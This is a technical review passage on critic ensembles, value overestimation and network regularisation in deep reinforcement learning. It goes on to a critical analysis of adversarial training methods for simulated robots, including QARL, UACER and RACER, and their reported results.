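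| Network regularisation | Layer normalisation; spectral normalisation; weight decay |
| Plasticity regularisation | Periodic resets of all network weights; an activation function that keeps both positive and negative signals (CReLU); an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss (SAM) |

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning, which tends to decline over a long training run. A reset restores it by reinitialising the networks while keeping the replay buffer.

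Seven of the 14 tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a dog. The other seven came from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm performs jobs such as hammering and pushing. Each design ran at 2 and at 16 updates per environment step, with ten random seeds per task, for a total of 17,920 training runs. Nauman and colleagues scored each method by averaging over all the designs that contained it, so a method scored well only if it helped in combination with many different methods.

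Layer normalisation and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than any of the three methods designed to reduce it. Resets did too, although they are meant to restore plasticity. One possible explanation is that taking the minimum of two critics removes only the errors on which they differ, whereas normalisation also limits the extrapolation they share. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't separate shared from individual errors.

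In both benchmarks, designs without pessimistic aggregation also performed better on average than designs with it, especially when they included some other form of regularisation. GPL was the least robust of all the methods. Resets were the most robust at 16 updates per step.

The dog tasks showed the largest effect. Ordinary SAC essentially fails on them, and researchers had mostly relied on agents that learn a model of the environment. Nearly all the best designs used layer normalisation, and at the high update ratio they also used resets. In runs of four million steps, the best design performed nearly as well as a model-based agent. Once a design had layer normalisation and resets, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference on these tasks, and every rule appeared among the leading designs.

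The exceptions are numerous enough to rule out a general recommendation:

- Layer normalisation did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation was the best choice overall. At the high update ratio, the critics' gradients on MetaWorld were orders of magnitude larger than on the Control Suite, which may be why limiting a layer's stretch helped there. It doesn't explain why layer normalisation failed.
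- Weight decay did little when added to SAC alone, but combined well with resets.
- TOP was an exception to the generally weak results of the pessimistic methods, particularly on the Control Suite.
- Clipped double Q-learning helped on locomotion tasks in the Control Suite but did clear harm on MetaWorld. It also hurt on a task called hopper-hop, where neither resets nor layer normalisation undid the damage. On a running quadruped it hurt by itself, but other regularisation removed the harm.

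MetaWorld agents often underestimated values as well as overestimating them, and runs with either error could perform well. A rule that only lowers value estimates is less useful in such a setting.

The results also didn't carry over clearly to agents that receive camera images instead of joint angles. In a smaller test with three seeds and one update per step, layer normalisation raised the score on hopper-hop from 75 to 116, but lowered it on acrobot, a two-link pendulum, from 173 to 88 and on a running cheetah from 727 to 680. The humanoid agents mostly learned nothing under any variant.

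The results from Nauman and colleagues are good evidence against taking the minimum over critics by default, but weaker evidence against training several critics and averaging them. The pessimistic methods they tested all tuned or applied a penalty, and none used a large ensemble such as REDQ's. They also took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, which put methods that need tuning for each task at a disadvantage.

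### Value divergence from exploding gradients

Some runaway estimates have little to do with choosing the highest of several noisy values. Hussing and colleagues studied them with a deliberately harsh test called priming. They collected 1,000 random transitions in a task where a simulated finger spins an object, then trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates before it collected more. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no Q-value can exceed 100, yet the critics' estimates grew by orders of magnitude. Longer priming led to larger estimates and lower returns afterwards.

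These agents already used the minimum of two critics. If both critics diverge, the smaller estimate is still enormous, and both are trained on a target computed from it. Clipped double Q-learning can correct an overestimate that affects one critic at a time, but here neither critic provides a reliable estimate.

Hussing and colleagues trace the divergence to actions missing from the data. The actor proposes an unseen action, the critic overrates it, and the resulting target produces a very large loss and so a very large gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients, which can prolong the divergence. To test the first step of this account, they added a loss that kept the actor's actions close to recorded ones, which greatly reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it.

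The estimates were wrong even for the state-action pairs in the training data. This counts against the common explanation that many updates make a critic overfit, since an overfitted critic would be accurate on that data. Estimates also diverged outside the artificial test, at unpredictable points during ordinary training on a running humanoid with 32 updates per step.

Weight decay and dropout both reduced the divergence. Dropout recovered a good part of the final return and weight decay less, and both needed a setting that depends on the task. What solved the problem in the priming test was a stricter cousin of layer normalisation, which divides the last hidden layer's output $x$ by its length:

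$$f(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2},\qquad |Q(s,a)|\le\lVert w\rVert+|b|.$$

The earlier layers then determine only the direction of $x$, and the output layer learns the scale of the values. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this feature normalisation began learning immediately and reached nearly the same return as an agent without priming.

On 15 Control Suite tasks, SAC with feature normalisation and eight updates per step did about as well as ordinary SAC with resets and 32 updates. Feature normalisation also let SAC learn the dog tasks with one update per step, where resets alone did no better than a random policy. This agrees with the other study, in which layer normalisation was important for the dog tasks, and suggests that the main obstacle there was unstable optimisation rather than too little pessimism.

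Increasing the update ratio from 8 to 32 slightly lowered the performance of the normalised agents. Resetting the actor recovered much of the loss, and resetting the critics as well helped further. Stable critics evidently don't prevent every failure at high update ratios.

Hussing and colleagues then asked whether a stable critic still needs a second one. On hopper-hop, a single critic with feature normalisation beat both a pair of normalised critics and ordinary SAC with resets. But this held in only a few environments, and in some others learning with a single critic was unstable. They conclude that the bias from selecting high estimates and the divergence caused by optimisation are probably separate problems, and that an agent needs protection against both.

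### Where the second critic still helps

Later work on the Control Suite supports keeping the minimum in at least some cases. *D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced D2AC, whose actor produces an action by removing noise in several steps, as an image generator does. Each of its two critics outputs probabilities for 201 possible returns between −1,000 and 1,000. D2AC applies clipped double Q-learning to these distributions by forming the target from the whole distribution of the critic with the lower average predicted return.

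Zhang and colleagues compared the full algorithm on three locomotion tasks with a version without clipped double Q-learning, a version whose paired critics output single numbers, and a version with one critic that outputs a single number. The full algorithm did best on every task. Removing either component clearly lowered the return, and removing both lowered it most.

All of D2AC's networks use layer normalisation, and its optimiser applies slight weight decay, so the minimum added something that network regularisation had not. The conflict with the larger study is weaker than it first appears, because Nauman and colleagues also found clipped double Q-learning effective for Control Suite locomotion. The result doesn't show how much layer normalisation contributed, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test D2AC without it.

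D2AC's critics can't output a value above the top of their range, which stops their estimates from growing without limit but doesn't correct overestimation within that range. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is at most 100, so a ceiling of 1,000 leaves ample room for ordinary overestimation. A more flexible actor may also be better at finding overrated actions, which would make a cautious target more useful for D2AC than for plain SAC.

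The closest comparison of ensemble sizes on fixed datasets is a small test of DOSER, the method of Wang and colleagues, which normally trains four critics. With two, it learned about as well on two datasets of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. This is weak evidence that extra critics are unnecessary in general, because HalfCheetah was also the robot on which SAC-N needed the fewest critics, and we can infer little about going from 500 critics to two from a reduction from four to two.

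DOSER also leaves its critics fewer value errors to correct. Its main target evaluates next actions that resemble the recorded ones, where the critics have data, instead of the actor's own next action, so the actor's overrated proposals don't enter that target. A separate penalty deals with them and distinguishes harmful proposals from promising ones.

DOSER first trains a model to remove noise from recorded actions. The model reconstructs familiar actions better than unfamiliar ones, so a large error marks an action as unfamiliar. A second model predicts the state the action would lead to. If that state is unfamiliar, or is worth less than the state the best familiar action would reach, a penalty pulls the action's estimated value towards the lowest possible return. Otherwise, DOSER trains the estimate towards a target slightly below the value of the best familiar action plus the expected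 improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a uniform penalty on every action their detector marked as unfamiliar. Over nine datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, the uniform penalty averaged 91.6 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and full DOSER averaged 93.2. The largest difference was on a replay buffer from a partly trained running agent, where the uniform penalty scored 58.8 and DOSER 63.0. Many recorded actions in that buffer are poor, so departing from them can help. On most of the other datasets the gap was about two points or less. They list an average of 77.6 for CQL, so most of DOSER's advantage over CQL doesn't come from treating promising actions more leniently. Better detection is one likely source, although DOSER and CQL differ in other ways too.

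Selective penalties introduce their own errors. When its prediction model was poorly trained, DOSER sometimes performed worse than the version with the uniform penalty because it misclassified bad actions as good. Filtering out predictions on which five such models disagreed did not noticeably improve performance.

### Where the minimum gets in the way

In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied agents with a small actor and full-sized critics, which suit robots with little onboard computing power. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights. Returns fell, as did the critics' average estimates and the randomness of the actions.

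The small actors did poorly partly because of their limited capacity, but also because they explored badly and left their critics with poor data. Mastikhina and colleagues found that a full-sized actor also did poorly when trained on data a small actor had collected. In the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt most, the smallest actor generally improved when trained on data from a full-sized one.

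Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean, or even their maximum, recovered much of the lost performance. On hopper-hop, a small actor trained this way sometimes beat a full-sized actor trained on the minimum. The mean also helped a full-sized actor that received only a third of the inputs.

By contrast, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay and partial resets raised the value estimates in many cases but barely improved returns. Network regularisation can stabilise a critic while leaving its target just as pessimistic. An agent that explores too little because its target takes the minimum over critics needs a different aggregation rule.

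Mastikhina and colleagues describe the low estimates as underestimation, but they compared them with the full-sized agent's estimates, not with actual returns. A worse policy has lower true Q-values, so some of the drop may be accurate. The gains from replacing the minimum with the mean or the maximum are better evidence that the minimum was limiting these agents' performance.

All three Control Suite studies that report harm from clipped double Q-learning include hopper-hop among the affected tasks. Hussing and colleagues suspect that this task is especially sensitive to pessimism. A robot that has learned to stand must try unstable movements before it discovers hopping, and a pessimistic critic may undervalue those movements. The studies' agreement makes the harm on this task fairly certain, but the overlap also means that they provide fewer independent examples of harm than their number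 suggests.

### How many critics current designs keep

Recent heavily regularised architectures no longer use large ensembles, but they do not always drop the second critic. SimbaV2 scales its internal activations and weight vectors to length one. According to Zhuang and colleagues, it uses a single critic in some environments and clipped double Q-learning in others. BRC, a large network with layer normalisation in every block, always trains two critics and uses their average. Like D2AC, both designs use critics that output probabilities over a fixed range of returns.

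These choices fit the evidence above. If taking the minimum of the critics' estimates helps on some locomotion tasks but hurts on hopper-hop and MetaWorld, no single setting can suit every environment. Averaging two critics keeps some of the benefit of an ensemble without the pessimism of the minimum.

Zhuang and colleagues add a further constraint to both designs. They freeze each large weight matrix $W_0$ in the critic's main blocks at its random starting value and train only a correction to it:

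$$W=W_0+BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, so their product can change $W$ in only a few independent directions. The number of these directions is the product's rank. In a small example, the unrestricted critic was the most accurate when critics were trained directly on the true values. When they had to bootstrap from data collected by another policy, a correction of rank one gave the smallest error. A constraint that reduces accuracy when a network learns from true values can thus reduce error when it learns from its own estimates.

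With SimbaV2 and BRC on hard Control Suite tasks, the restricted critics had lower training losses than the originals and matched or beat them on most tasks. Zhuang and colleagues kept each architecture's aggregation rule, so their results show that network regularisation can improve a critic under either rule, but not which rule is better.

### Matching the defence to the failure

Ensembles, network regularisation and value penalties overlap in their effects, but each leaves some failures untouched.

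| Failure | Pessimistic aggregation | Network regularisation | Value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of errors that differ between critics | Lowers the estimates where critics disagree | Shrinks the errors but doesn't stop the selection | Lowers estimates only for unfamiliar actions |
| Errors common to all critics | Cannot detect them | Can reduce those caused by steep or unlimited extrapolation | Can reduce those on actions missing from the data |
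| Divergence from exploding gradients | Doesn't stop it | Feature normalisation stopped it in the priming test; dropout and weight decay helped partly | May remove the unseen actions that trigger it |
| Good actions rated too low | Can cause this | Rarely helps if the target is pessimistic | Can cause this |

For an agent that learns by interacting with its environment, network regularisation is a better first step than a large ensemble. It needs far less computation and addresses a failure that an ensemble does not. The type of regularisation has to suit the task, because layer normalisation did so badly on MetaWorld. Whether to also take the minimum over several critics' estimates then depends on the bias that remains.

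Combining regularisation with the minimum of two critics becomes too pessimistic when regularisation reduces overestimation faster than it reduces the critics' disagreement. Suppose normalisation has reduced the overestimation in the critics' mean from 5 to 1 at each choice, but their estimates still differ by 6 on average. The minimum is half that gap below the mean, so it is 2 too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error could accumulate to nearly 200 for a walker whose true value is 300. If normalisation had also reduced the gap to 1, the minimum would be 0.5 too high, and using it would do no harm.

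This is most likely when critics disagree for reasons other than overestimation, for instance because the agent has reached new states or the returns are noisy. Comparing the critics' estimates with returns from rollouts can reveal it. If a regularised agent's estimates are already below its actual returns, replacing the minimum with the mean is worth trying next. The same change is worth trying on an agent that explores poorly for other reasons, such as a very small actor.

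Defences are easier to combine when the dataset is fixed, because an agent that can't collect new data loses nothing by not exploring. Ghasemipour and colleagues' ensembles needed a value penalty in most of the robot mazes, and ReBRAC combines two critics with layer normalisation. Too much pessimism still ties the policy to the recorded actions, which does little harm when an expert produced the data but a lot when the recorded behaviour is poor. DOSER's settings follow this pattern. On the running and hopping robots, its penalty is 50 times stronger for datasets that include expert runs than for those from partly trained agents.

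## Critic ensembles against a trained adversary

Action values are harder for critics to estimate when an adversary learns alongside the protagonist, because they depend on the adversary's responses, which keep changing. An ensemble can reduce some of the resulting error. In the most thorough test so far, however, the best way to combine the critics was to raise their estimate where they disagreed, whereas a defence against overestimation would lower it.

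### A game with alternating updates

Adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the protagonist's. The ideal outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Computing one exactly is impractical for a robot with continuous actions, so *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) alternates between training the protagonist for some rounds with the adversary frozen and training the adversary with the protagonist frozen. On the walker, the adversary chooses a two-dimensional force on each foot, or four numbers in total.

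The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that faces one fixed opponent can overfit to its behaviour. Developers control the adversary's strength mainly by setting the maximum force it can apply. A stronger adversary exposes the protagonist to worse outcomes, but very large forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the robot from ever doing its task.

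### Stale data and diverging critics

The protagonist's critics treat the adversary as part of the environment. The Q-value they try to learn is therefore a different function for each adversary policy $\pi_a$. If $a^p$ is the protagonist's action and $a^a$ the adversary's, it satisfies

$$Q(s,a^p\mid\pi_a)=\mathbb{E}_{a^a\sim\pi_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'^p\mid\pi_a)\big].$$

Suppose a long stride is worth 60 while the adversary pushes at random moments. The adversary then learns to push just as the foot leaves the ground, and the stride is worth only 40. The replay buffer still holds transitions from the earlier period, when the stride ended well more often than it does now. A critic that learns equally from old and new transitions will value the stride between 40 and 60.

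*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem for teams of cooperating agents in the video game StarCraft. An agent without a replay buffer can gradually track changes in its teammates' behaviour, but an agent with one keeps learning from obsolete experience. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) distinguishes this problem from the ordinary instability of bootstrapping. Adversarial training involves both changes in another player's policy, which alter the function the critic should learn, and changes in the critic's own estimates, which alter the targets it learns from.

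The original RARL largely avoided stale data because it used TRPO, an algorithm that learns from newly collected episodes. Later versions replaced TRPO with SAC, which learns from a replay buffer. In the simulated-robot experiments described below, the protagonist collects five episodes of 500 steps in each of 200 iterations, or 500,000 transitions in all. The buffer holds a million, so it never discards any. By the end, only about 0.5% of its contents come from play against the latest adversary.

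Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first weights the loss on each stored transition by the probability that the other players would take the recorded actions now, divided by the probability that they would have done so when it was recorded. This corrects the average, but the weights can vary widely. If an adversary once spread its four force components evenly over their ranges and now uses only a tenth of each range, a few transitions get a weight of 10,000 and the rest get zero. The second gives the critic an extra input indicating the age of the data, so it can learn different values for different stages of training.

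A critic ensemble can reduce the value error that arises when the adversary's new attacks push the robot into states that the buffer barely covers. The critics extrapolate differently in those states, so averaging their estimates cancels part of the error. The ensemble does not correct errors from stale data, because all of a player's critics learn from the same buffer and so share those errors.

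Some of the instability has nothing to do with critics. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied a system simple enough to give both players exact gradients. In one example, the state is a single number, the distance from balance, and each step multiplies it by

$$2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

where $K$ is the protagonist's parameter and $L$ the adversary's. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary ($L=0$), the factor is 0.63, so the system returns to balance. If training then holds $K$ fixed and improves the adversary, $L$ rises until it passes about 2.5, where the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit. More accurate value estimates could not prevent this, since the example contains no estimation error. The remedy was a different schedule, which trains the adversary to its best response before every small protagonist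 update. It provably converges if the protagonist can withstand the worst disturbance at the start.

### A protagonist that avoids disagreement and an adversary that seeks it

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave both players ensembles and opposite attitudes to disagreement. Their players took turns controlling a car in a racing simulator. During training they scored actions by

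$$\hat Q_P=Q_P-0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_P),\qquad \hat Q_A=Q_A+0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_A),$$

where the variance is taken over ten estimates of the same action's value. If a sharp turn has an estimated value of 5 with a variance of 4, and a gentle turn has 4.8 with a variance of 0.2, the protagonist's scores are 4.6 and 4.78, so it turns gently. The adversary's rule favours actions whose effects its own estimates disagree about.

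The car has only nine possible actions, so a Q-network scores all of them and the agent picks one directly. The method is therefore not actor-critic, since it has no actor that follows the gradient of the estimates. The agent still uses the ensemble after training, choosing actions by the mean of its ten estimates. These estimates come from ten output branches on shared layers, so errors in those layers can affect all ten.

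The protagonist first drove alone for 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward at all if the adversary joined too early. After that, the adversary took one step for every ten of the protagonist's. Pan and colleagues subtracted 2.5 for each step in which the car was damaged or stuck, and compared the average penalty per episode at each method's best:

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversary |
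|---|---|---|---|
| One Q-network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, both variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The ensemble alone reduced the penalty under attack from 4.0 to 2.5, and training against an adversary reduced it to 1.0. Adding both variance terms reduced it to 0.1, equivalent to one bad step in 25 episodes. But the protagonist's variance penalty made almost no difference under attack when training used random disturbances (2.0 against 2.1), and the large gain appeared only when the adversary also sought variance. Pan and colleagues did not test the two terms separately in adversarial training, so the gain may come mostly from an adversary that finds more instructive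 crashes. They also do not report how much the results varied between runs.

The variance measures how much the estimates differ, not how likely a crash is, though Pan and colleagues call it a measure of risk. If the car has hit the same wall hundreds of times, all ten estimates of the value of steering into it can be similarly low. The variance term then adds nothing, and the protagonist avoids the wall because the estimated value is low.

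### An adversary that becomes less random

A simpler way to protect early learning is to start with a clumsy adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* introduced QARL, in which both players are SAC agents with two critics each. The adversary's temperature $\alpha$, the weight on its entropy bonus, determines how consistently it picks the most damaging push. In theory, its policy satisfies

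$$\pi_a(a^a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-J(s,a^a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $J(s,a^a)$ is the protagonist's return after the push $a^a$. QARL draws temperatures from a distribution whose mean starts at 0.05 and moves towards 0.001. Suppose one push lowers the return by 0.1 more than another. At a temperature of 0.05 the adversary chooses it about seven times as often, and at 0.001 it almost never chooses the other.

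The algorithm lowers the temperature only while the protagonist's estimated return stays above a threshold, and limits each change so that the adversary's behaviour doesn't shift too abruptly. It also stores the temperature with each transition and gives it to the networks as an input. This only partly resembles Foerster and colleagues' second remedy, because an adversary can learn a new attack while its temperature stays the same.

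Across 15 simulated tasks with ten runs each, QARL achieved 4.2% higher final performance than SAC trained without an adversary, and 48.7% higher robustness to changes such as altered masses and friction. RARL with SAC agents improved robustness by 10.1% but reduced performance by 5.7%. A variant that gradually raised the adversary's maximum force, instead of lowering its randomness, did worse than SAC on both measures. In a maze with strong wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and advance with the others, while RARL converged to a policy that failed.

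### Five critics and decaying optimism

UACER (Wu et al., December 2025) keeps QARL's curriculum but gives each player five critics instead of two. To keep the critics' errors different, it starts each critic from its own random weights, with added noise, and randomly assigns the nonlinear activation functions in the critic's layers.

The combined estimate is the mean plus a multiple of the critics' standard deviation, and the multiple shrinks during training:

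$$Q_E(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\kappa_n\,\sigma(s,a),\qquad \kappa_n=0.85\,e^{-3n/N}+0.15,$$

where $n$ is the current iteration and $N=200$ is the total. The multiple starts near 1, falls to 0.34 halfway through and ends at 0.19, so the rule never becomes neutral. If the five critics value an action at 280, 295, 300, 305 and 320, the combined estimate is about 315 at the start and 303 at the end, whereas the minimum is 280 throughout. UACER uses this estimate in both the targets and the actors' objectives. The adversary applies the same rule to its own return, so it is optimistic about attacks whose effects are uncertain.

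To test the finished policies, Wu and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a fresh adversary against it. This test is harder than replaying the training adversary, which the protagonist may have learned to counter. It isn't a true worst case, because the fresh adversary also has to learn and may miss the most damaging attack. The average returns over five runs, out of a possible 500, were as follows.

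| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

In the cartpole task, a cart must swing a pole upright and earns a reward only once the pole is nearly balanced. Two more methods scored zero on this task. On Hopper-Hop, no earlier method averaged more than about 15.

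Wu and colleagues label the spreads as standard errors, but some are too large for that. The standard error of five scores that are never negative cannot exceed their mean, and QARL's cartpole entry has a mean of 111 and a spread of 189. The spreads are almost certainly standard deviations, and a later paper by the same team labels identical baseline figures that way. If so, UACER's lead over QARL is about ten times its standard error on Hopper-Hop and four times on Walker-Run. On Cheetah-Run it is less than one standard error, so five runs do not establish an advantage there.

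UACER also made training steadier on three of the four tasks, measured by the average drop in the protagonist's robustness score between evaluations. On Walker-Run the drop was 1.7%, against 4.5% for QARL. On Cheetah-Run it was 7.7%, slightly smaller than QARL's but larger than those of the other four methods, including SAC without an adversary (4.5%).

### Why less overestimation does not explain the gain

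Wu and colleagues removed UACER's components one at a time and measured returns under altered masses and friction, with no adversary present. Replacing the optimistic rule with the minimum reduced returns the most on all four tasks. Cutting the ensemble to two critics also lowered robustness and slowed learning on most tasks. Removing the measures that keep the critics different mattered mainly on Cartpole-Swingup Sparse and Hopper-Hop.

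They then compared the optimistic rule with three pessimistic ones, all using the same ensemble. One took the minimum of the five critics. The other two subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean; the multiple fell from 1 to 0 in one and rose from 0 to 1 in the other. The optimistic rule did best on every task.

If UACER worked mainly by removing overestimation, the pessimistic rules should have done at least as well, because they lower the estimates while UACER raises them. The increase can be large. A Walker-Run agent that earns 342 over 500 steps collects about 0.68 per step, so its actions are worth roughly 68. If the critics' standard deviation is 1, the final multiple adds 0.19 to each target, which could accumulate to 19 through bootstrapping. Stale data from a weaker adversary also raise the estimates.

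On Hopper-Hop, using the plain mean with no optimism bonus also produced less robust policies than a decaying bonus, as did a bonus fixed at one standard deviation. A linear decay performed closer to UACER's exponential decay, but the agent learned more slowly. These results fit Wu and colleagues' explanation that the bonus encourages the protagonist to explore early, then fades as reliable estimates become more useful. An agent under attack needs to try unfamiliar recovery movements, and taking the minimum undervalues them.

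The adversary may not be essential to this effect. UACER's relative gain is largest on Hopper-Hop, where several studies without an adversary found that clipped double Q-learning did harm. QARL uses the minimum of two critics, so part of UACER's advantage may come simply from dropping that minimum. Running SAC with UACER's rule and no adversary would show how much, but Wu and colleagues did not include that comparison.

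They also attribute the results to more stable and accurate Q-values without measuring value error directly. Their evidence is the returns and how steady those returns were. Comparing the critics' estimates with rollouts against the current adversary would show whether the estimates became more accurate or whether their errors only shifted in a more useful direction.

It is also unclear how far UACER's results reflect better defence rather than better training attacks, because both players received ensembles and no version gave five critics to the protagonist alone. Better critics could make the adversary's attacks more effective and so give the protagonist better practice, but they could also make the adversary too strong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* warns that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is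 easier than learning a stable controller, and that an overly strong adversary can reduce robustness.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of critics from two to ten on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop. Robustness generally improved up to five critics, then levelled off or declined. They suggest that extra critics are redundant and complicate policy learning. Errors shared by the critics would also explain the levelling off, but not the decline. Growing optimism is an unlikely cause of the decline, because the expected standard deviation hardly changes as critics are added.

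UACER's additions also improved RARL and another adversarial method, MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to the players' updates to help them escape poor solutions. They did not improve MixedNE-LD on the cartpole task, where returns stayed near zero. Any number of critics will have little to learn from if the protagonist almost never reaches a reward.

### The theorem behind UACER

Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the combined estimate approaches the true value. It assumes that every critic's estimate is right on average and has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. As the number of training iterations $N$ grows, the theorem states,

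$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q_E-Q^*\big|\;\le\;0.15\,\sigma,$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value and 0.15 is the constant part of the multiple. The assumption of unbiased critics is already a strong one, because it excludes the overestimation that an actor's search produces. It also treats $Q^*$ as fixed, although the protagonist's true values change whenever the adversary does.

The proof has a gap even if one accepts these assumptions. It splits the error into two parts:

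$$|Q_E-Q^*|\;\le\;|\mu-Q^*|+\kappa_n\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the critics' observed standard deviation. It then lets the first part vanish as training continues. But an unbiased mean is right only on average, and its error in any one case shrinks with the number of critics, not with the number of iterations. For five independent critics, the assumptions guarantee only that the expected error of the mean is at most $\sigma/\sqrt5\approx0.45\sigma$. Nothing in them makes $\sigma$ itself fall during training.

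The second part has a smaller mistake. At the last iteration $n$ equals $N$, so the multiple is $0.85e^{-3}+0.15\approx0.19$ however long training lasts, and the argument supports a limit of about $0.64\sigma$ instead of $0.15\sigma$. If each critic is typically wrong by 10, the average error could be as large as 6.4 instead of 1.5, and larger still if the critics are correlated. The theorem does not explain why UACER performs well. In particular, it gives no reason to prefer optimism, because adding a bonus to an unbiased mean can only bias it upwards.

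### Two critics that must roughly agree

In September 2026, the same five researchers published RACER, which handles disagreement differently. It keeps SAC's two critics and uses their minimum in the target. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks make the critics diverge, and that the minimum, which is below the critics' mean by half the gap between them, then causes persistent underestimation.

RACER therefore adds a penalty on disagreement to each player's critic loss:

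$$L=\sum_{i=1,2}\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a))^2}{4(S+\epsilon)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the average size of the two critics' estimates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength, normally $10^{-4}$. The purpose of dividing by $S$ is to let one setting of $\lambda$ suit tasks with different reward scales. It doesn't quite achieve this. If all rewards become ten times larger, the ordinary loss grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so the penalty has a tenth of its former relative weight. Without the division, both terms would grow equally.

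With the loss as published, the penalty is also extremely weak. Suppose the target lies midway between the two estimates. The ordinary loss then already pulls the critics together, with a gradient of $Q_1-Q_2$ on the first critic, while the penalty adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2S}\,(Q_1-Q_2).$$

When the estimates are about 50, which is realistic for Walker-Run, the penalty's pull is a millionth as strong as the ordinary one. The penalty could matter more early in training, when the estimates are close to zero.

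RACER also changes the adversary's reward, from $-r$ to $-(r+R(s))$. The term $R(s)$ is large when the robot is at risk, for instance when the walker's torso is low or tilted, so the adversary has less to gain from pushing it into a position it can't recover from. The game is no longer strictly zero-sum. In a separate test on Walker-Run, weakening attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than leaving them unchanged, and strengthening them made training much worse.

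In the ablations, each component improved on QARL, and the combination did best. The new adversary reward mainly sped up early learning, while the penalty made training smoother. Wu and colleagues also show that RACER's critics disagreed less than QARL's during training. That comparison used the full method, so the milder adversary may explain some or all of the reduction.

The test of penalty strength gives weaker support. These are robustness scores over five runs, and the row without a penalty is plain QARL.

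| Strength $\lambda$ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 ± 48 | 93 ± 131 | 233 ± 35 | 295 ± 28 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 239 ± 55 | 67 ± 63 | 232 ± 33 | 294 ± 23 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 264 ± 46 | 132 ± 144 | 241 ± 21 | 301 ± 36 |
| 10⁻³ | 205 ± 56 | 88 ± 58 | 221 ± 21 | 285 ± 16 |
| 10⁻² | 216 ± 49 | 122 ± 34 | 240 ± 26 | 298 ± 36 |

A penalty strength of 10⁻⁴ was best on all four tasks, but 10⁻³ was worse than no penalty on all four, and 10⁻² was better than no penalty on all four. It is hard to explain by a gradual trade-off between agreement and diversity why the penalty would help, then harm, then help again as it gets stronger. Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, so chance could account for much of the pattern, particularly with a penalty this weak.

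### Diversity or agreement

UACER and RACER both make the protagonist's values less pessimistic than QARL's, so they conflict less than they appear to, even though UACER is designed to keep critics different and RACER is designed to bring them together. RACER's penalty narrows the gap between its two critics, which moves their minimum up towards the mean. UACER uses an estimate above the mean instead of the minimum.

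UACER uses disagreement among its critics to find actions worth exploring, so forcing them to agree would remove the exploration bonus. RACER treats disagreement as noise that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates turns into error. Both can be partly right, because RACER applies its penalty to actions in the replay buffer, where the critics have data and ought to agree, while an exploration bonus is most useful for unfamiliar actions. In EDAC's experiments with fixed datasets, useful critics likewise agreed on recorded actions and disagreed on others. But UACER's random activation functions make its critics differ everywhere, and RACER's penalty can also affect unfamiliar actions, because one set of weights produces all of a critic's estimates.

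The two methods share only two test tasks. Their baseline scores on those tasks are identical to the last decimal, so the results appear to come from the same set-up and baseline runs. The returns against a fresh adversary were:

| Task | QARL | RACER | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Cheetah-Run | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 | 313 ± 30 |
| Hopper-Stand | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 | not tested |
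| Cartpole-Balance | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 | not tested |

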